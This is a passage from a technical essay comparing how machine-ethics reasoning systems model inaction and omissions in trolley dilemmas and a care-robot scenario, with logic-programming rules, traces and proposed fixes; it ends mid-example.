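Bonnemains and colleagues then evaluate each decision under three ethical frameworks. Under the consequentialist framework, doing nothing is unacceptable because five people alive is better than one. Under the deontological framework, a decision's acceptability depends only on whether it is good, neutral or bad in itself. They classify both decisions as neutral, so both are acceptable. Under the doctrine of double effect, doing nothing is unacceptable, on the assumption that five deaths are out of proportion to one life saved.

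"Do nothing" still receives the same three verdicts when the alternative is pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Pushing him also fails the test of double effect, so neither option is acceptable under that doctrine. This is odd, because people usually cite the doctrine to explain why the agent should stand by.

The five deaths are formally an effect of the event, not of the decision, but the function that selects the event takes only the decision as its input. "Do nothing" therefore makes the train hit five people in every state, even if someone else has already moved the switch. The programmer worked out this outcome in advance, and the event is only a name for it. The state contains no switch or train to check, because Bonnemains and colleagues include only facts that the agent's decision changes.

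In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) model decisions instead of actions because an agent can decide not to intervene, or to let another agent do something, and a model of actions alone has trouble with both. That is a good reason, but it makes the deontological framework harder to apply. Someone has to enter whether each decision is good or bad in itself, and they admit that this is especially difficult when the agent does not act. They give the example of an agent that sees one person lying to another and does not react.

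### Refraining as an action without consequences

HERA, a software library for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", treats inaction differently. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe a situation with true-or-false variables and equations that link them. Exactly one action variable is true in each option. For the trolley problem, $a_1$ is throwing the switch, $a_2$ is refraining, $c_1$ is the death of the one and $c_2$ is the death of the five:

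$$c_1 := a_1 \qquad c_2 := \neg a_1$$

The variable for refraining, $a_2$, appears in neither equation, so it has no consequences. The five deaths follow from *not throwing the switch*, $\neg a_1$.

With only two options, $a_2$ and $\neg a_1$ are always true together, but HERA's test for causes gives different results for them. Under this test, one thing causes another if both hold and the second would not have held without the first. If we make $a_2$ false and leave $a_1$ unchanged, the five still die, so refraining did not cause their deaths. If we make $\neg a_1$ false, the agent throws the switch and the five live, so not throwing it did cause their deaths. The model thus represents the same omission as both an action, $a_2$, and the absence of an action, $\neg a_1$, but its version of double effect evaluates only $a_2$, which does not cause the deaths.

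Lindner and colleagues deliberately defined refraining so that it never causes harm directly, though it might let harm happen. This builds the distinction between doing and allowing into the notation. But the man who sits on a woman's chest until she suffocates has the same two options, getting up and refraining. Her death follows from his not getting up, so in this notation he only lets her die.

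The utilitarian principle forbids refraining from throwing the switch. Each death counts as −1 and each survival as +1, so throwing the switch scores 4 and refraining scores −4. HERA's Pareto principle forbids an option only if another is better in some respect and worse in none. It permits both options, since under each one someone dies who would survive under the other.

It is less clear whether the principle of double effect permits refraining. Lindner and colleagues mark the principle as not applicable in their summary of results, because refraining has no direct consequences to examine, but they write in their discussion of the trolley problem that it permits refraining. Their formal definition implies that refraining is forbidden. It requires the agent to intend some good consequence, but an agent can intend only consequences that its action influences, and refraining influences nothing.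 "Not applicable" seems the most sensible of the three answers, since the principle was meant for actions with effects.

HERA can also derive deaths through intermediate steps. In another of its test cases, an overloaded boat will sink unless the crew throws the biggest person overboard. One equation makes the boat sink if they don't, and another makes the three other passengers die if it sinks. The biggest person dies either way. Here even the Pareto principle forbids refraining, because throwing that person overboard saves three lives without adding any harm.

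### Watching the train go straight

Pereira and Saptawijaya (2009), in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, use a logic programming system called ACORDA, which assumes each possible decision in turn and derives what would follow. Their name for inaction is "watching":

```
expect(watching).
train_straight <- consider(watching).
end(die(5)) <- train_straight.
```

The first line makes watching available. Under the other two, the train goes straight if the agent watches, and five people die if it does. A separate declaration prevents the agent from combining watching with throwing the switch.

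The train's movement now comes between the decision and the deaths, but the number of deaths is still fixed at five. The program derives a death on the side track only if a human is there. It makes no such check on the main track, so it would still derive five deaths from watching even if all five people had walked away. Pereira and Saptawijaya reuse these lines in every version of the trolley problem they model.

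Whether the program eliminates watching depends on the alternatives. The program first discards any decision that saves the five through an intentional killing. The programmers themselves label which outcomes involve one. The program then compares deaths among the remaining decisions. In the switch case, throwing the switch kills one person unintentionally, so the program eliminates watching. In the footbridge case, it has already discarded pushing the man, so only watching is left. *Moral Decision Making with ACORDA* (Pereira and Saptawijaya, 2007) gives a shorter version of the program that allows any number of people on the side track. Once there are five, this version eliminates throwing the switch instead.

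Watching can never count as an intentional killing, because that label applies only to outcomes in which the agent saves the five. An agent who stood by because he wanted the five dead would get the same verdict as one who stood by because he was reluctant to kill.

### A simulation without an action

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) do not include a "do nothing" option in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. They use the event calculus, a logic of how events change conditions (fluents) over time, and add operators for belief, intention and obligation. Under one axiom, the trolley moves along its track and reaches position 23 after 23 time steps if nobody interferes. Two people stand at positions 4 and 5 on the first track, and a third stands at position 3 on the second. The paper uses two potential victims on the first track instead of five because any number above one gives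 the same dilemma.

Inaction is a simulation in which no action occurs. The trolley rolls on and hits the two people because they are standing on the track. A programmer could change the outcome by moving them off the track, without rewriting an option.

However, this system's test for double effect checks whether the doctrine allows a given action, and does not determine whether the agent may do nothing. Switching the trolley passes the test, and pushing someone in front of it fails because that person's death is the means of saving the others. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote a separate formula by hand that obliges the agent to save both people, though they would have preferred the agent to derive this obligation from more basic premises. On the footbridge, the agent violates the obligation if it stands by and the doctrine if it pushes.

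*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019), a follow-up to HERA, combines derived deaths with an explicit option for inaction, an "empty action" with no preconditions and no effects. In its example, a tram starts in front of a lever set to the right. At time 1, an automatic event moves the tram onto the track that the lever selects, and at time 2 the tram kills whoever is there. Pulling the lever changes only the lever's position. A plan contains one action for each time step, and empty actions fill any steps left over at the end.

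The empty plan therefore leads to five deaths, although they are not part of the plan. The utilitarian principle forbids it. A rule against causing harm always permits it, because the plan has no real actions that one could remove to prevent the harm. A stricter rule based on Asimov's First Law forbids any plan that ends in a harm another plan would have avoided, so it forbids both pulling the lever and leaving it alone.

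| System | What stands for inaction | Where the deaths come from | Verdict on inaction at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnemains and colleagues | the decision "do nothing" | an event listed for that decision | unacceptable (consequentialist, double effect); acceptable (deontological) |
| Lindner and colleagues, HERA | an action variable with no consequences | an equation for not throwing the switch | forbidden (utilitarian); permitted (Pareto); unclear (double effect) |
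| Pereira and Saptawijaya | the decision "watching" | a fixed rule that five die if the train goes straight | eliminated, because throwing the switch kills fewer |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | a simulation with no action | the trolley's movement and the victims' positions | none |
| Lindner and colleagues, action plans | an empty action | the tram's movement | forbidden (utilitarian, Asimov); permitted (no causing of harm) |

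### One option, many omissions

For the care robot, a single "do nothing" option with the effect "Ann and Ben fall" covers three omissions but doesn't link any of them to a particular fall. If Ben's door is locked, only two omissions remain, but the option keeps the same name and effect.

Pereira and Saptawijaya ran into this problem in a version of the footbridge case. Either a man or a rock is next to the agent, and either would stop the trolley. Watching is acceptable if the only alternative is to push the man, but not if the agent could have pushed the rock. Watching leads to five deaths in both situations, so they added a rule that eliminates any outcome in which five people die while a rock is nearby. This works, but it relies on the rock's presence to establish what the agent failed to do, so a scenario with a crate instead would need another rule.

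The option also fails when the agent is doing something else. If the robot steadies Ann with one arm and leaves the other idle, "do nothing" does not apply, and no other entry represents its failure to steady Ben. The programmer could add "Ben falls" to the effects of steadying Ann, but then helping Ann would appear to cause Ben's fall.

Bonnemains and colleagues do something similar in their drone dilemma. A military drone is on its way to destroy a missile launcher when a missile heads for a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can block the missile, which will destroy the drone and leave the launcher free to attack an ammunition factory, or it can continue its mission. The dilemma has no "do nothing" option, although their general assumptions include one. Continuing the mission produces the event "destroy launcher", whose consequences include harm to the civilians. Formally, then,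 the civilians come to harm because the drone destroys the launcher, when in fact they come to harm because it does not block the missile. A third option, hovering in place, would have exposed the mistake, since the missile would still hit the shed.

HERA's equations avoid this error. We can give the care robot three actions, steadying Ann, steadying Ben and refraining, and write that Ben falls if the robot does not steady him. If the robot steadies Ann, Ben falls, but he would also have fallen if it had not steadied her, so his fall is not a consequence of helping her. But refraining is false when the robot steadies Ann, and double effect covers only the consequences of the action the robot performs, so it leaves out Ben's fall. The utilitarian principle still counts it. Lindner and colleagues note that with more than two options, not performing one particular action is no longer enough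 to represent refraining.

One of Pereira and Saptawijaya's programs goes further by deriving deaths from the omission of one particular action. The agent can turn the trolley onto an empty loop that leads back to the five people, and can then shove a man onto the loop to stop the trolley. If the agent throws the switch but does not shove the man, it is not merely watching, yet the program derives five deaths from a rule that contains the condition "not consider(shoving)". The programmers had to write this rule specially for this case.

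### The hitman on the track

Stating the deaths in advance causes a different problem, which Sarmiento and colleagues trace to the lack of any mechanism for working out causes. One shortcut they criticise, which they attribute to Bonnemains and colleagues among others, is for the programmer to make the deaths intrinsic effects of the options. Pulling the lever then becomes much like shooting someone, and both options look bad in themselves because each has death among its effects. It would be the same mistake to list fire among the effects of pressing a light switch. Berreby and colleagues had already complained in 2015 of "atomic answers" that fail to represent the underlying dynamics.

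The criticism is slightly unfair to Bonnemains and colleagues, who put an event between the decision and the deaths and rate both decisions as neutral. But they also entered that rating by hand, so the system still does not determine whether pulling a lever counts as killing.

The other shortcut is to compare the state before the agent's choice with the state at the end, and attribute every change to the agent. Sarmiento and colleagues object with a case in which a hitman shoots one of the people before the train diverts. If the victim is the worker on the side track, the comparison attributes a death to the agent who diverted the train, because everyone was alive at the start and one person is dead at the end. But the worker was already dead when the train arrived. Diverting it killed nobody and saved five, yet a rule against killing would have forbidden it. Their objection is to comparing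 states, but listing "one person dies" as an effect of diverting the train leads to the same error. Sarmiento and colleagues think such errors are unavoidable once other agents can act and several actions can happen at once.

They fix this by having the lever affect the trolley's movement and letting the program derive any deaths from that. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's simulation already does this, as does the 2019 model with the tram. Sarmiento and colleagues also list HERA among the few systems that can establish causal relationships, although its trolley equations link the switch directly to the deaths.

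Deriving the deaths does not solve the problem of the busy agent, however. In the 2019 model, a robot that spends a time step steadying Ann performs no empty action in that step, so the model does not separately represent its failure to steady Ben. The plan would still be impermissible under the rule based on Asimov's law if another plan would have kept Ben on his feet, but the rule applies to the plan as a whole and does not identify which missing action was at fault.

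### When two options are enough

None of this matters much for the original trolley problem, which has one agent, one available action and certain outcomes. Doing nothing is the same as not throwing the switch, so one entry can represent the only omission. An agent that throws the switch leaves no other action undone, so the problem of the busy agent cannot arise. The stated deaths are correct because the philosopher who invented the case fixed them. A rule that counts deaths would compare the same numbers even if the model included wheels, tracks and a theory of causes.

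Sarmiento and colleagues accept that this is why the shortcuts seemed workable. The field's testing methods also encouraged the shortcuts. Nallur (2020) observes in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that many researchers count an implementation as successful if it resolves a dilemma in a particular way. A two-option encoding can pass that test without representing omissions in general.

A rule that depends only on outcomes could work with stated effects even in a larger problem, provided someone wrote out every combination of actions. The care robot has seven such combinations. With ten tasks and two arms it would have 56, each with its own list of who falls and who doesn't, and locking the door to Ben's room would remove ten of them. Someone who asked why Ben fell would still find no entry for the robot not steadying him.

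## Omissions as events tied to particular actions

The 2018 model by Berreby and colleagues adds that missing entry by pairing every action an agent can perform with a second event, which represents the agent not performing it. Steadying Ben is `act(robot,steady_ben)`, and omitting to steady him is `omit(robot,steady_ben)`. Either can appear in a trace with its time step, so the programmer no longer has to list Ben's fall among the effects of helping Ann.

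Berreby and colleagues use only seven rules for this and explain most of them in a sentence or two, without showing step by step how they work. The traces below come from applying the printed rules by hand. The complete program, which Berreby and colleagues released separately, may differ from those rules.

### Why each omission names an action

An event normally happens at some place and time, but an omission seems to be something not happening. Varzi (2007), in *Omissions and Causal Explanations*, argues that it makes no sense to add "negative events" to the ordinary ones. In Varzi's view, people who mention omissions are often describing ordinary events in negative terms. For example, if Sally saw Johnny not leave, the event she saw may have been Johnny hiding in the kitchen.

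Berreby and colleagues, citing Varzi, tie every omission to an action so that they can speak negatively about positive events. They take no side in the philosophical debate, but for the purposes of the program they class omissions as a kind of event.

These two decisions do not fit together well. If hiding is also on the program's list of actions, the trace will contain `act(johnny,hide)` and `omit(johnny,leave)` as two events, whereas Varzi would count one event with two descriptions. Varzi also admits that redescription sometimes fails. Suppose Johnny eats a sandwich and reads a book instead of turning off the gas, and there is an explosion. Neither eating the sandwich nor reading the book is dangerous. Varzi concludes that "Johnny's failure to turn off the gas" does not refer to any event, even though the explosion happened because he did not turn it off. The 2018 program needs an event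 there, so it effectively has negative events.

Tying omissions to actions is still useful because it determines how many omissions there are. Clarke (2012) points out that absences are hard to tell apart. For example, it is unclear whether Jane's lack of an iPhone is the same absence as her lack of an Apple smartphone. The program allows at most one omission for each agent, listed action and time step, so someone who stands idle in a kitchen omits many things at once. Berreby and colleagues accept this consequence and prefer it to a single, general failure to act.

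The number of omissions depends on the programmer's list of actions, though. If the list has separate entries for pressing the alarm and calling the nurse, a care robot that does neither commits two omissions where most people would see one.

### When an omission occurs

In the 2017 version of Berreby and colleagues' model, an action occurs whenever its preconditions hold and an agent performs it. The 2018 version adds priorities between events, and its main rule for omissions refers to them. In this excerpt and the ones that follow, `D` is the agent, `X` is the task and `T` is the time step. We leave out an argument that numbers the simulation.

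```
complete(omit(D,X),T) :- complete(act(D,X),T),
    not performs(act(D,X),T),
    not overtaken(act(D,X),T).
```

An action is "complete" when it is available, which mainly means that its preconditions hold. Under the rule, an omission is complete if the action is available, the agent does not perform it, and no higher-priority event overtakes it. A complete omission occurs unless an event with priority over it is also about to happen.

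The first condition already improves on a single "do nothing" option. If Ben is behind a locked door, steadying him is not complete, so the program derives no omission, and nobody has to rewrite an entry when the door opens or closes.

The third condition is for events that cannot happen together. *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques*, a French article by Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia from the same year, calls two events incompatible if, for example, one destroys a precondition of the other or their effects are opposite. The programmer must give one of them priority, and if both are about to happen, only the one with priority occurs. Compatible events need no priority and can occur in the same step.

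Suppose that a timer locks a door at step 1, and that locking has priority over opening. A robot that tries to open the door at step 1 will fail, so a robot that does not try should not count as omitting to open it. But the program derives "overtaken" only for actions that an agent performs. An omission requires that the agent does not perform the action, so the further condition that the action is not overtaken is then always true and excludes nothing. The program therefore records that the robot omitted to open the door, although the robot could not have opened it.

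This looks like an oversight, since the paper's explanation makes clear that the condition is meant to have an effect. A programmer could fix the condition by checking directly whether a higher-priority event is about to happen.

### Omitting the same thing twice

If an agent leaves a light on for an hour, the rule above would produce an omission at every step of that hour. Berreby and colleagues wanted to prevent such repetition, so they made an action unavailable in the step after its omission:

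```
complete(act(D,X),T) :- {not holds(F,T) : prec(F,act(D,X))}0,
    not occurs(omit(D,X),T-1).
```

The first line requires that none of the action's preconditions fails. The second requires that the agent did not omit the same action one step earlier.

Suppose that a light is on, that an agent can switch it off, and that the agent never does. Over four steps, the rules give this trace:

| Step | Light | Is switching it off available? | Omission in the trace |
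|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | yes | yes |
| 2 | on | no, because the agent omitted it at step 1 | no |
| 3 | on | yes | yes |
| 4 | on | no, because the agent omitted it at step 3 | no |

The rule makes the omission recur every second step while the light stays on, so it does not prevent repetition. At steps 2 and 4, the trace contains no omission, just as if the agent had been in another building.

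The effect is worse for agents that hesitate. An agent that waits for one step cannot turn off the light at step 2, because the program treats the action as unavailable. Another rule discards every scenario in which an agent performs an unavailable action, so a planner that used the model would never consider waiting one step and then turning off the light. Without the blocking rule, there are five scenarios, because the light can go off at any of the four steps or stay on. With the rule there are three, because the light can go off only at step 1 or step 3, or stay on. A lifeguard who hesitated for one step before diving in would likewise have to wait for another.

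One alternative is to record an omission only when an action first becomes available, and to leave the action available afterwards. The light example would then produce one omission, and the agent could still switch the light off at any step. But this would lose information when an agent's circumstances change. If the care robot has both arms full at step 1 and a free arm at step 2, its omission to steady Ben is forced at first and then chosen. A program that recorded only the first omission would leave out the chosen one, which people are more likely to blame the robot for.

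### An omission with the priority of an action

A further rule passes an action's priority on to its omission:

```
priority(omit(D,X),E) :- priority(act(D,X),E).
```

If an action takes precedence over some event `E`, then omitting the action does too. No rule covers the opposite direction, so an event that takes precedence over the action does not automatically take precedence over its omission.

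The trolley problem illustrates this effect. In their French article, Berreby and colleagues divide the main track into numbered sections. The train starts on section 0 and the five people are on section 3. The agent can throw a switch while the train is on section 0, or push a man off a bridge over section 1. Every action has priority over the train's movement, presumably so that the agent can throw the switch before the train passes it. If the agent does nothing, the train moves one section in each of the first three steps and hits the five at step 4. The article's model doesn't include omissions, and it refers readers to the other 2018 paper for them.

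Adding the omission rules to the same example gives a different trace:

| Step | Omissions | Train |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | throwing the switch, pushing the man | stays on section 0 |
| 2 | none | moves to section 1 |
| 3 | pushing the man | stays on section 1 |
| 4 | none | moves to section 2 |
| 5 | pushing the man | stays on section 2 |
| 6 | none | moves to section 3 |
| 7 | pushing the man | hits the five |

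The omissions take precedence over the train's movement, so the train stands still whenever one occurs. An agent's omissions to push anyone while on or near a bridge therefore make the train hit the five people three steps later than it would have without the rules.

This also suggests a better reason for the blocking rule than the one in the paper. Without the rule, the agent would omit to push the man at every step, the train would never move, and the agent could save five people by doing nothing. The rule makes an omission work like passing a turn in a board game, so the agent passes at step 1 and the train moves at step 2. This would work quite well if throwing the switch were the only available action. Throwing it also takes up a step in which the train does not roll forward, so the train would start moving at step 2 whether or not the agent acted. But some actions, such as pushing the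 man, stay available, and they cause a problem because the agent then gets another turn every second step.

### Reversed effects

Berreby and colleagues want an omission to have consequences, because their causal relations link events through the fluents that those events make true or false. They therefore give each omission the opposite effects of its action:

```
effect(omit(D,X),F) :- effect(act(D,X),neg(F)).
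```

`neg(F)` means that the fluent `F` is false, so omitting an action makes true whatever the action would make false. Under a second rule, the omission makes false whatever the action would make true. For example, switching off a lamp makes "the lamp is lit" false, so omitting to switch it off makes it true. If a robot's action would make "Ben is steady" true, omitting that action makes it false.

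If nothing else happens in the room, these effects change nothing, because the lamp was already lit and would have stayed lit by inertia. Berreby and colleagues write that an omission leaves the state of the world as it was, and that the reversed effects are "causal" and not "operational". But the printed program uses the same predicate, `effect`, for both, so the rules that compute the next state treat an omission's causal effects the same way as an action's physical effects.

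A power cut illustrates the problem. Suppose it is an automatic event that occurs when the grid has a fault and the supply is still working. It makes "there is power" and "the lamp is lit" both false. At step 1, an agent beside the lamp leaves the switch alone, and the power fails.

The cut stops inertia from carrying "the lamp is lit" forward to step 2. But the program also has a rule that makes a fluent true at the next step if any event has that effect, and the omission has the effect of keeping the lamp lit. At step 2 the lamp is lit even though there is no power. No second cut can occur, because the supply is already gone, so the lamp stays lit at every later step. If the agent had been too far away to reach the switch, there would have been no omission, and the lamp would have gone out at step 2.

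The outcome even depends on how the programmer words the fluent. Suppose it is "the lamp is dark" instead of "the lamp is lit". Switching off the lamp and cutting the power both make this fluent true, and omitting to switch off the lamp makes it false. When one event makes a fluent true and another makes it false in the same step, the printed rules always make it true, so the lamp now goes dark although the story is the same.

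A defender of the model could reply that the programmer should have set a priority. Few programmers would think to rank switching off the lamp against cutting the power, since both have the same effect on the lamp and are therefore compatible. But the omission and the power cut have opposite effects, so by the standard in the French article one of them needs priority. If the cut has priority, the lamp goes out, but the omission disappears from the trace. If the omission has priority, the power cut has to wait a step because somebody did not switch off the lamp. The first option is clearly better, though it loses the record that the model was meant to provide.

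The same conflict can arise between two agents. Suppose Ben is off balance, and both the care robot and a nurse are close enough to steady him. Steadying him makes "Ben is off balance" false. At step 1, the nurse steadies him and the robot does nothing. The robot's omission makes "Ben is off balance" true, which overrides the nurse's help, so Ben is still off balance at step 2. If the robot had been in another room, the nurse's help would have worked.

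One more rule concerns fluents that normally last for a single step, such as the ringing of a doorbell:

```
holds(F,T+1) :- occurs(omit(D,X),T), holds(F,T), nonInertial(F).
```

When any omission occurs, every fluent of this kind lasts another step. If the bell rings as an agent leaves a lamp on, the bell keeps ringing for another step, although it has nothing to do with the lamp. Extending these fluents makes some sense if an omission is a turn in which nothing else happens, but events with no priority relation to the omitted action still occur in that step, as the power cut did.

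A programmer could fix the lamp example fairly easily by giving reversed effects their own predicate, which the causal rules could use but the rules for the next state could not. The power cut would then put the light out, and the nurse would steady Ben. The causal rules already attribute an effect to an event only if the effect is true in the next state, so they would not attribute the light to the omission if the light had gone out.

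This repair would create a new problem for the train. Throwing the switch takes the train off section 0, so omitting to throw it has the reversed effect of putting the train on section 0. In the printed model, the omission's priority keeps the train there anyway, so the two rules give the same result. If a programmer removed the inherited priority but kept the reversed effects, the train would roll forward to section 1 and also remain on section 0. Separate predicates would prevent this and leave little purpose for the inherited priority. The rules for omissions depend on one another more than their short explanations suggest, so anyone who changes one should probably rerun the others.

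### The care robot, one action at a time

The rule that Berreby and colleagues use to generate scenarios sets a lower limit of 0 performed actions per step and an upper limit of 1:

```
0 {performs(A,T) : action(A)} 1 :- time(T).
```

The name of each action includes its agent, so the upper limit applies to all agents in the scenario combined. If the nurse acts in a step, the robot cannot act in that step.

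For the care robot alone, with Ann, Ben and the alarm within reach, this leaves four of the seven scenarios and excludes the three in which the robot uses both arms.

If the robot steadies Ann, the trace contains two omissions, `omit(robot,steady_ben)` and `omit(robot,press_alarm)`. If it does nothing, there are three. Locking Ben in his room removes his omission from either trace. All of this is correct as far as it goes, and it is more than a "do nothing" option can provide. But the trace has no place to record whether an omission was forced or chosen, and robots with different bodies can produce the same trace:

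| What the robot does | Omissions in the trace | If the robot has two arms | If the robot has one arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadies Ann | steadying Ben, pressing the alarm | both chosen | both forced |
| Does nothing | steadying Ann, steadying Ben, pressing the alarm | all chosen | all chosen |

The missing labels can be inferred from a limit of one action per step for a robot with one arm, but not for a robot with two. Under this limit, all of an agent's omissions in a step are forced if it performs an action and chosen if it performs none. When a two-armed robot uses only one arm, this rule labels all its omissions as forced, including omissions of actions the idle arm could have performed.

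The limit also combines badly with the rule that makes an action unavailable after its omission. Suppose the robot has enough time to do all three tasks one after another, and that a finished task does not need doing again. It should need three steps. The printed rules require five:

| Step | What the robot does | Omissions in the trace | Unavailable because of an earlier omission |
|---|---|---|---|
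| 1 | steadies Ann | steadying Ben, pressing the alarm | none |
| 2 | nothing | none | steadying Ben, pressing the alarm |
| 3 | steadies Ben | pressing the alarm | none |
| 4 | nothing | none | pressing the alarm |
| 5 | presses the alarm | none | none |

By helping Ann first, the robot omits the other two tasks, and it cannot start either in the next step. At step 2 it stands idle beside a man who needs steadying, but the trace contains no omission for that step. No other order is faster. With *n* tasks all available from the start, the robot needs 2*n* − 1 steps, so ten tasks would take nineteen.

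The example that Berreby and colleagues use avoids these difficulties. Paul comes across a car wreck with an injured driver. He can give first aid, take the driver to safety and call for help. The example allows these actions only in that order, although a real bystander could phone for help while giving first aid. If Paul does everything except call, the driver partly recovers, and Paul can then help with rehabilitation. Because Paul has only one decision to make at a time, a limit of one action never forces him to omit anything, so any omission is chosen.

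Berreby and colleagues rely on this feature of the example when they number the alternative scenarios for their counterfactual tests. They identify each alternative by the times at which a volition (their term for an action or an omission) went the other way, reasoning that "only one volition is possible per time". Yet their omission rule produces a volition for every available action, performed or not. If the care robot does nothing at step 1, its three omissions all lead to alternative 1, in which it performs all three tasks at once with two arms. If it steadies Ann at step 1, then in alternative 1 it steadies Ben and presses the alarm while letting go of Ann. Neither alternative shows what would have happened if the robot had steadied Ben and otherwise behaved the same.

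Sarmiento and colleagues later criticized work in the field for leaving out concurrent events, which excludes many ordinary situations. In the 2018 model, several omissions and automatic events can occur in one step, and only the number of actions performed is limited. Raising that limit from 1 to 2 would restore the three missing scenarios. But the omission rule applies to each missing action separately and does not check whether the robot could have performed it alongside what it was doing. The trace would contain `omit(robot,steady_ben)` whether the robot's other arm was pressing the alarm or idle.

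## Using concurrency to separate forced omissions from chosen ones

A program can check whether the robot had a free arm for Ben only if it can represent the robot doing two things at once. Bourgne, Sarmiento and Ganascia added this ability in 2021, in the action layer of the *ACE modular framework for computational ethics*. As Bourgne describes the framework, the action layer turns a scenario into a trace, a causal layer works out which events in the trace caused which others, and an ethical layer evaluates the agent's actions under one or more moral principles.

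The abstract for the ACE framework describes its modelling of omission as precise, but doesn't define an omission or explain what makes the modelling precise. A year later, the group published a complete action language whose rules for simultaneous events are enough to build a test that separates forced omissions from chosen ones. The test below is reconstructed from that language, so its details may differ from ACE's treatment.

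### Sets of simultaneous events

In the language of Sarmiento and colleagues, the set $E_t$ contains every event that happens at time $t$, both actions and automatic events. For an action to happen, its preconditions must hold and it must be triggered, normally by the agent's decision to perform it. Omissions can therefore occur when the preconditions hold but the trigger is missing.

Two events interfere if their effects contradict each other. For example, the care robot might press a bed's "up" button with one arm and its "down" button with the other, which would make "the bed is raised" both true and false. A priority, written $e > e'$, can determine which event happens, as in the 2018 model.

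A sequence of these sets is valid if it meets three conditions at every time step:

- The preconditions of every event in $E_t$ hold in the state $S_t$.
- No event in $E_t$ has priority over another event in $E_t$.
- Every automatic event whose preconditions hold is in $E_t$, unless some event in $E_t$ has priority over it.

The actions in $E_t$ must be exactly those in the scenario, so a scenario has no trace if it lists two actions for the same time and one has priority over the other.

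These conditions rule out pairs of actions only when there is a priority between them, so they can allow pairs that interfere. Suppose the programmer forgets to set a priority between the two bed buttons. The robot can then press both at once. An effect counts only if it changes something, so only "up" has an effect when the bed is down, only "down" has an effect when it is up, and the bed always switches position. This prevents a contradictory state, but no real bed works like that, and nothing in the model shows that a priority is missing. Any test that relies on these conditions therefore depends on the programmer having set the right priorities.

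### Testing whether one more action fits

The test adds an available action that the agent did not perform to the set of actions the agent performed, then checks whether the enlarged set is still valid. The omission was chosen if the enlarged set is valid and forced if it is not.

To write this as a formula, let $P_t$ be the set of actions that the agent performed at time $t$. Let $\text{fits}(S_t, X)$ mean that some set of events meets the three conditions in state $S_t$ and contains exactly the actions in $X$. For an omitted action $a$,

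$$\text{chosen}(a,t) \iff \text{fits}(S_t,\; P_t \cup \{a\})$$

$$\text{forced}(a,t) \iff \neg\,\text{fits}(S_t,\; P_t \cup \{a\})$$

The formula must add $a$ to the agent's actions rather than to the full set of events, or it could classify a chosen omission as forced. Suppose Ben's fall is an automatic event that happens when he is off balance, and that steadying him has priority over it. If the robot steadies Ann and leaves its other arm idle, $E_t$ contains two events, steadying Ann and Ben's fall. Adding "steady Ben" to that set would make it invalid, because it would then contain both an action and an event over which that action has priority. The omission would count as forced, and the robot would be excused for not preventing Ben's fall because Ben fell. The formula avoids this by keeping only the actions and recomputing the automatic events. With both residents steadied, Ben does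 not fall, so the set is valid and the omission is chosen.

An automatic event can also have priority over an action, as when a timer locks a door at the moment the robot could have tried to open it. The program should not record an omission in such cases.

For a scenario with one agent, a few rules are enough to add the test to the program that Sarmiento and colleagues print in their appendix:

```
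barred(A,T)  :- triggered(U,_,T), auto(U,_,_), priority(U,A).
can_do(A,T)  :- action(A,Pre,_), holds(Pre,T), time(T),
                not barred(A,T).
omitted(A,T) :- can_do(A,T), not performs(A,T).

clash(A,B)   :- priority(A,B).
clash(A,B)   :- priority(B,A).
forced(A,T)  :- omitted(A,T), performs(B,T), clash(A,B).
chosen(A,T)  :- omitted(A,T), not forced(A,T).

:- performs(A,T), not happens(A,_,T).
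```

`A` and `B` are actions, `U` is an automatic event and `T` is the time step. An underscore stands for an argument that the rule does not need. The first group of rules finds the omissions, excluding actions such as opening the door that the timer locks. The second group compares each omitted action with each action the agent performed. This is enough to check the enlarged set because the performed actions are already compatible with one another.

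The last line discards any scenario in which an action the agent performs does not occur. This check is needed because the printed program is more lenient than the formal definition. If one action in a scenario has priority over another, the program accepts the scenario and silently leaves out the lower-priority action. Someone could then add "steady Ben" to the scenario, get a normal trace back and conclude that the action fits, although nobody steadies Ben in that trace. In 2018, Berreby and colleagues guarded against this by requiring every performed action in a scenario to occur.

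Other agents complicate the test. Suppose there is room for only one helper beside Ben, and the nurse steps in while the robot stands idle. Steadying Ben fits with the robot's inaction but not with what the nurse did. Nothing the robot was doing forced the omission, but calling it chosen would be misleading because the robot could not have reached Ben. A program can detect such cases by running the test once with the robot's own actions and once with everyone's. If the omitted action fits with the robot's own actions but not with everyone's, another agent prevented it.

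### Adding tasks to what the robot did

When everything is within the care robot's reach, the test should show that adding a task gives a valid set unless the robot is already performing the other two.

| Tasks performed | Number of scenarios | Omissions in each scenario | Most tasks the robot could have added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 3 chosen | 2 |
| one | 3 | 2 chosen | 1 |
| two | 3 | 1 forced | 0 |

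The bottom row contains the scenarios that the 2018 model excludes by allowing only one action per step. The last column shows why chosen omissions shouldn't be counted as separate failures. The idle robot has three chosen omissions, but it could have avoided only two of them. A program could find the largest group of omitted actions that the robot could have performed together, but an ethical rule is needed to decide which group it should have picked.

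### Why priorities between pairs are not enough

The care robot's limit is hard to express in the 2022 language. Suppose steadying Ann, steadying Ben and pressing the alarm are three single actions. The programmer wants to allow any two of them together, but not all three.

Preconditions cannot rule out all three tasks together while allowing each pair, because the language checks them in the state before the step. Both arms are free then, so a precondition such as "the robot has a free arm" holds for every task. An automatic event with priority over one of the tasks would prevent that task in every combination. The remaining option is a priority between the tasks themselves, but a priority always relates two events, so one that rules out all three tasks together also rules out a pair. For example, giving steadying Ann priority over steadying Ben would stop the robot from steadying both at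 once, although it has an arm for each. So if every pair of available actions is valid, the set of all three is valid too, and the test would wrongly label the third omission as chosen.

The programmer can solve this by naming the arm in each action. The three tasks become six actions, such as steadying Ben with the left arm and steadying Ben with the right. Each action moves an arm to a particular place, so two different tasks for the same arm have contradictory effects, and the programmer can set a priority between them:

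```
priority(use(M,ann),use(M,ben))   :- arm(M).
priority(use(M,ann),use(M,alarm)) :- arm(M).
priority(use(M,ben),use(M,alarm)) :- arm(M).
```

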